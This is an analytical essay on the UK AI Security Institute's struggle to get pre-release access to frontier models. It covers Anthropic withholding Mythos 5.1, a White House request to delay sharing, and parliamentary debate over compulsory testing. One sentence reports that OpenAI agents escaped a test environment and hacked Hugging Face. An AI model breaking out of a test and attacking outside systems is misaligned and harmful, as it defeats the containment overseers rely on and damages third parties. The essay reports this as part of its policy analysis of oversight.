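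The government's other answer to the shortage of expertise was AISI. According to a UK Parliament transcript, the minister for AI told a parliamentary committee on 25 February 2026 that AISI complemented the regulators with a deeper understanding of models before deployment, and that it often spoke to Ofcom. Sharing one team of specialists is cheaper than hiring one for every regulator. But AISI can pass on that understanding only for models its staff have seen, so if a developer withholds a model from AISI, the regulators will know less about it too.

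The complaint about capability was still being made in August 2026, when the Royal Statistical Society warned the minister for AI in a letter that Britain's regulatory framework had developed faster than the "evaluation capability and methodological tools" needed to support it. Statisticians have an interest in making this argument, since they would do some of the evaluating. By then the government had closed DSIT, the department that had promised the £10 million, and moved science into a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

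## Access to unreleased models from 2024 to December 2026

AISI gained access to more unreleased models after the committee's 2024 report, although no law required companies to provide them. In November 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published the results of joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they did the same for OpenAI's o1. These were the first results AISI had published for models it tested before release. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies that, according to Politico, had not been giving AISI such access in April.

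In 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving it to AISI, but later that year it gave AISI Gemini 3 before release, according to an MP's question on Parallel Parliament.

In April 2026 AISI published an evaluation of how well an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model could carry out cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes one of the tests, a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Long attacks are hard because one failed step can end them. A model with a 96% chance of getting each step right would complete all 32 about 27% of the time.

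Ten attempts is a small sample, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A simulated network may also be easier to attack than a real one with people defending it. But the test gave the government evidence that a model could now carry out a long attack from start to finish, the kind of warning AISI was set up to provide.

### The minister's answer of January 2026

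The MP who mentioned Gemini 3 asked whether AISI had received the same pre-release access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, replied on 14 January 2026 that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it was testing or had access to. He cited "commercial and security sensitivities" and said AISI aimed to publish results where possible.

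Donelan had given only the commercial reason in 2024. That reason was weak in this case because the MP had asked about models already public. The new security reason hardly justified withholding the bare fact that a test had taken place. The answer left unclear whether xAI or Meta had ever given AISI an unreleased model.

### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the original Mythos. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not given AISI the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to the newspaper, British officials feared American AI companies were becoming more protectionist.

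Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) went slightly further on 9 September, reporting that Anthropic had "declined to submit" the model, which would mean AISI had asked for it. In 2024, the committee had wanted ministers to separate refusals from other gaps in access. This case shows why, since neither AISI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether AISI made a request.

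The Cabinet Office, which by then shared responsibility for AI policy, did not criticise Anthropic. Its spokesperson told the trade publication ITPro that AISI still worked closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release the previous week. The government was therefore willing to name a model when the news was favourable, although Narayan had refused to comment on individual models eight months earlier.

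Some MPs were already doubtful about voluntary cooperation. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in the new Parliament, wrote to Narayan after OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering new statutory requirements.

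Onwurah also objected to Matt Clifford, who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, taking a senior lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research. No public evidence connects his appointment at Anthropic to Mythos 5.1.

### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Politico attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and an unnamed senior American official said the aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received them. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". An unnamed British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg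 the next day.

Nobody confirmed the request on the record. Stan notes that both companies refused to comment and that the White House did not respond to questions. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, did acknowledge on the record that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. In its announcement, Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones.

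It seems likely that Anthropic held the model back because of the US government, not because it objected to AISI. The government had already intervened in June, when it temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, and cut off foreign users. But Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision about AISI, and Politico reported only that the company "appears" to have agreed to the request.

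As reported, the request concerned the order of testing and did not rule out British tests before release. If the unnamed official was right that the policy covered every new frontier model, American testers presumably saw GPT-6 Astra first and still left AISI time to test it before launch. Whether AISI has that time depends on how long the American review takes. Clifford had warned MPs in 2023 that competition would reduce how long companies were willing to spend on testing, and a company in a hurry may launch as soon as the American testers have finished.

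AISI also can't simply rely on the American results. Semafor reported that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, and that organisations on the left and right were asking for its release. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote on X that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart and called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent".

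### Was this the first time?

The Financial Times described Mythos 5.1 as the first major model that a company had kept from AISI before launch. Earlier evidence contradicts this, unless "kept from" means a deliberate refusal by a company that was already cooperating. The public record is short:

| Model | Did AISI have it before release? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, version unclear (by April 2024) | Yes | Politico's report |
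| Claude 3 (March 2024) | No | Politico's report |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Yes | AISI's published results |
| o1 (December 2024) | Yes | AISI's published results |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | No | TIME's report |
| Gemini 3 (2025) | Yes | MP's question |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Yes | Cabinet Office statement |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | No | Financial Times report and AISI's director |

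Politico's account of 2024 relied on anonymous sources, and at least one writer has disputed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better counterexample, because TIME confirmed that AISI did not have it before its release. AISI may well have lacked pre-release access to other models too, including models from xAI and Meta. Mythos 5.1 seems to be the first publicly known case in which AISI probably could not test a model before release because of a foreign government's wishes, rather than a company's own choice or slow negotiations.

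### Access after the request

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, allowing American developers to give AISI early access again. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about it, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The British government gave partial confirmation the next day. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan, now minister for AI, said AISI was evaluating "the latest generation" of models after work with developers and the US government. He did not name the models or say whether the companies had released them. If they included Mythos 5.1, AISI was testing it about six weeks after launch.

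The Next Web had suggested judging Anthropic by its next frontier model. If AISI received that model before release, Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception. Both Anthropic and OpenAI released newer models that autumn, but ministers do not appear to have said which of them AISI received before release.

### What happened to the promised law

In January 2025 ministers promised to consult on a "highly targeted" AI bill, but the government never introduced it. The Tony Blair Institute said officials were drafting one, but the consultation does not seem to have opened, and in November 2026 MPs reported that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, wrote that the government could not agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

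Ministers instead used an existing bill to address AI, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) notes that the King's Speech in May 2026 carried the bill over into the new session of Parliament. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help ministers understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

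In an opinion piece for UnHerd, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argued that the clause would make a much bigger change. She said it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require developers to test their models, and penalise those that did not comply. She also complained that the government had tabled it so late that Parliament would have perhaps one day to examine it.

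Even on Smith's reading, the clause would not clearly give AISI access to unreleased models. She says a developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company or data centre used its model. Such use normally begins after release, so a developer could still launch a model without showing it to AISI and face the new powers only once an essential service depended on it.

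### The November 2026 committee report

Two parliamentary committees called for stronger rules that autumn. The first, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, discussed in September having regulators test AI products before they reach the market. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the committee wanted a new body to oversee the whole AI supply chain.

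The second dealt more directly with AISI's problem. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), House of Commons paper HC 689, identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the "lack of statutory powers for model access". The MPs praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". It also does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

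This committee is separate from the 2024 committee, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which was still at work under Onwurah in September. It examines the department that took over science when the government closed DSIT. Its formal remit covers only part of AI policy, because Narayan worked in both the new department and the Cabinet Office. Like the 2024 committee, it had a majority from the governing party, with seven Labour members out of eleven and a Labour chair, Liam Byrne.

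The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's inquiry was far quicker than the 2024 committee's. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), from the same committee, describes a first hearing on 13 October at which former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained why safety concerns had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered questions, including about how they worked with AISI. The MPs agreed their report, the first of a planned series, four weeks later.

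The MPs made recommendations on all ten gaps and treated access as only one of the powers the state lacked. Two others were the power to require safety evidence before release and the power to restrict or halt deployment. A law could grant one of these powers without the others. If Parliament gave AISI only a right to examine models, a company could still launch a model on schedule after AISI found a serious danger in it.

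They also suggested that five approaches might be needed together: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety. They asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. The 2026 report treats the lack of legal powers as a problem in itself, whereas the 2024 committee had wanted the government to be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments failed.

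### The argument over compulsory testing

The argument for compulsory access is that a company can end voluntary access at any time, for its own reasons or because someone else asks it to. Mythos 5.1 showed that this could happen with one of the most capable models in the world. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute dependent on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth".

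On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary in Andy Burnham's government, put the opposing case on the BBC. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that developers build the best models in the United States and, some time later, in China, so regulation was "not something any one country could pass a law for". Faisal's *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that a legal step would be "counterproductive" if Britain "lost access to the frontier models".

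The risk Reynolds described is real. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union, where AI regulation is stricter. Without the newest models, Britain would lose tools for finding weaknesses in its own software, while attackers elsewhere might still have them. Even the November report states that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction.

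But these figures are weak evidence of what a testing law would do. Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7%, and the gap between Britain and the EU is only four percentage points. A two-week test run alongside the company's own would be far less of a burden than an open-ended approval process. Reynolds's argument is strong against a demanding British licence but much weaker against a short, fixed testing period.

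Britain also lost early access to Mythos 5.1 through a decision made in Washington, even though it had not passed any such law. This weakens the idea that holding back from regulation secures access. But the episode also showed how easily access can disappear, and a minister might reasonably not want to give the White House another reason to restrict it.

EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that Reynolds's alternative was to keep relying on existing regulators. Those regulators can deal with a bank's or a hospital's use of AI. But the Conservative government had accepted in February 2024 that the most capable general-purpose models did not fit any one regulator's remit, and Reynolds's approach leaves that problem unsolved.

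A better argument for keeping some of AISI's work voluntary is that good testing needs a company's engineers to explain the model, switch off logging and answer questions, and a law can compel a company to give access more easily than it can compel it to be helpful. The November report calls for voluntary cooperation to be "protected and strengthened", so legal powers were evidently meant to back up that cooperation rather than replace it.

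### When another government asks for the delay

The 2024 committee's proposal to name companies that refused access assumed that refusing would embarrass them. The Mythos 5.1 case tested this assumption, because the press named Anthropic within days. But Anthropic could say it was following its own government's wishes, and the British government was not willing to criticise it. Publicity may still have put some pressure on Washington, since the reported reversal came 17 days after Politico revealed the request. British diplomacy or the end of the American review could explain the reversal equally well.

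A British legal duty would help much more against a request from Washington than against a formal American order such as the export restrictions of June. If Washington had only made a request, Anthropic could have replied that British law required it to give AISI the model. The duty would also have given Anthropic a reason to schedule the tests early. But a company facing two conflicting laws will usually obey the government that can do more to it, and for an American developer that is almost always the United States.

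The easiest rule for Parliament to enforce would require companies to let AISI test a model before offering it in Britain. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it would not have broken such a rule. The rule would protect British customers from untested products, but it would not warn the government about a model that someone could use abroad to attack British systems. A broader duty covering models not yet on sale in Britain would provide that warning, but it would be hard to enforce against a company with few staff or assets in the country.

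The EU's experience supports the same conclusion. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of talks before it began testing the older Mythos 5 in September. According to Bloomberg, ENISA had no access to Mythos 5.1 at the time. ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act, so this doesn't directly test the Commission's powers, but the Act evidently did not give European testers access to the newest model.

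An agreement with Washington would address the problem more directly, for instance by letting British and American testers examine a model at the same time. The two institutes worked that way on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. Byrne's committee has asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it wants Britain to pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.
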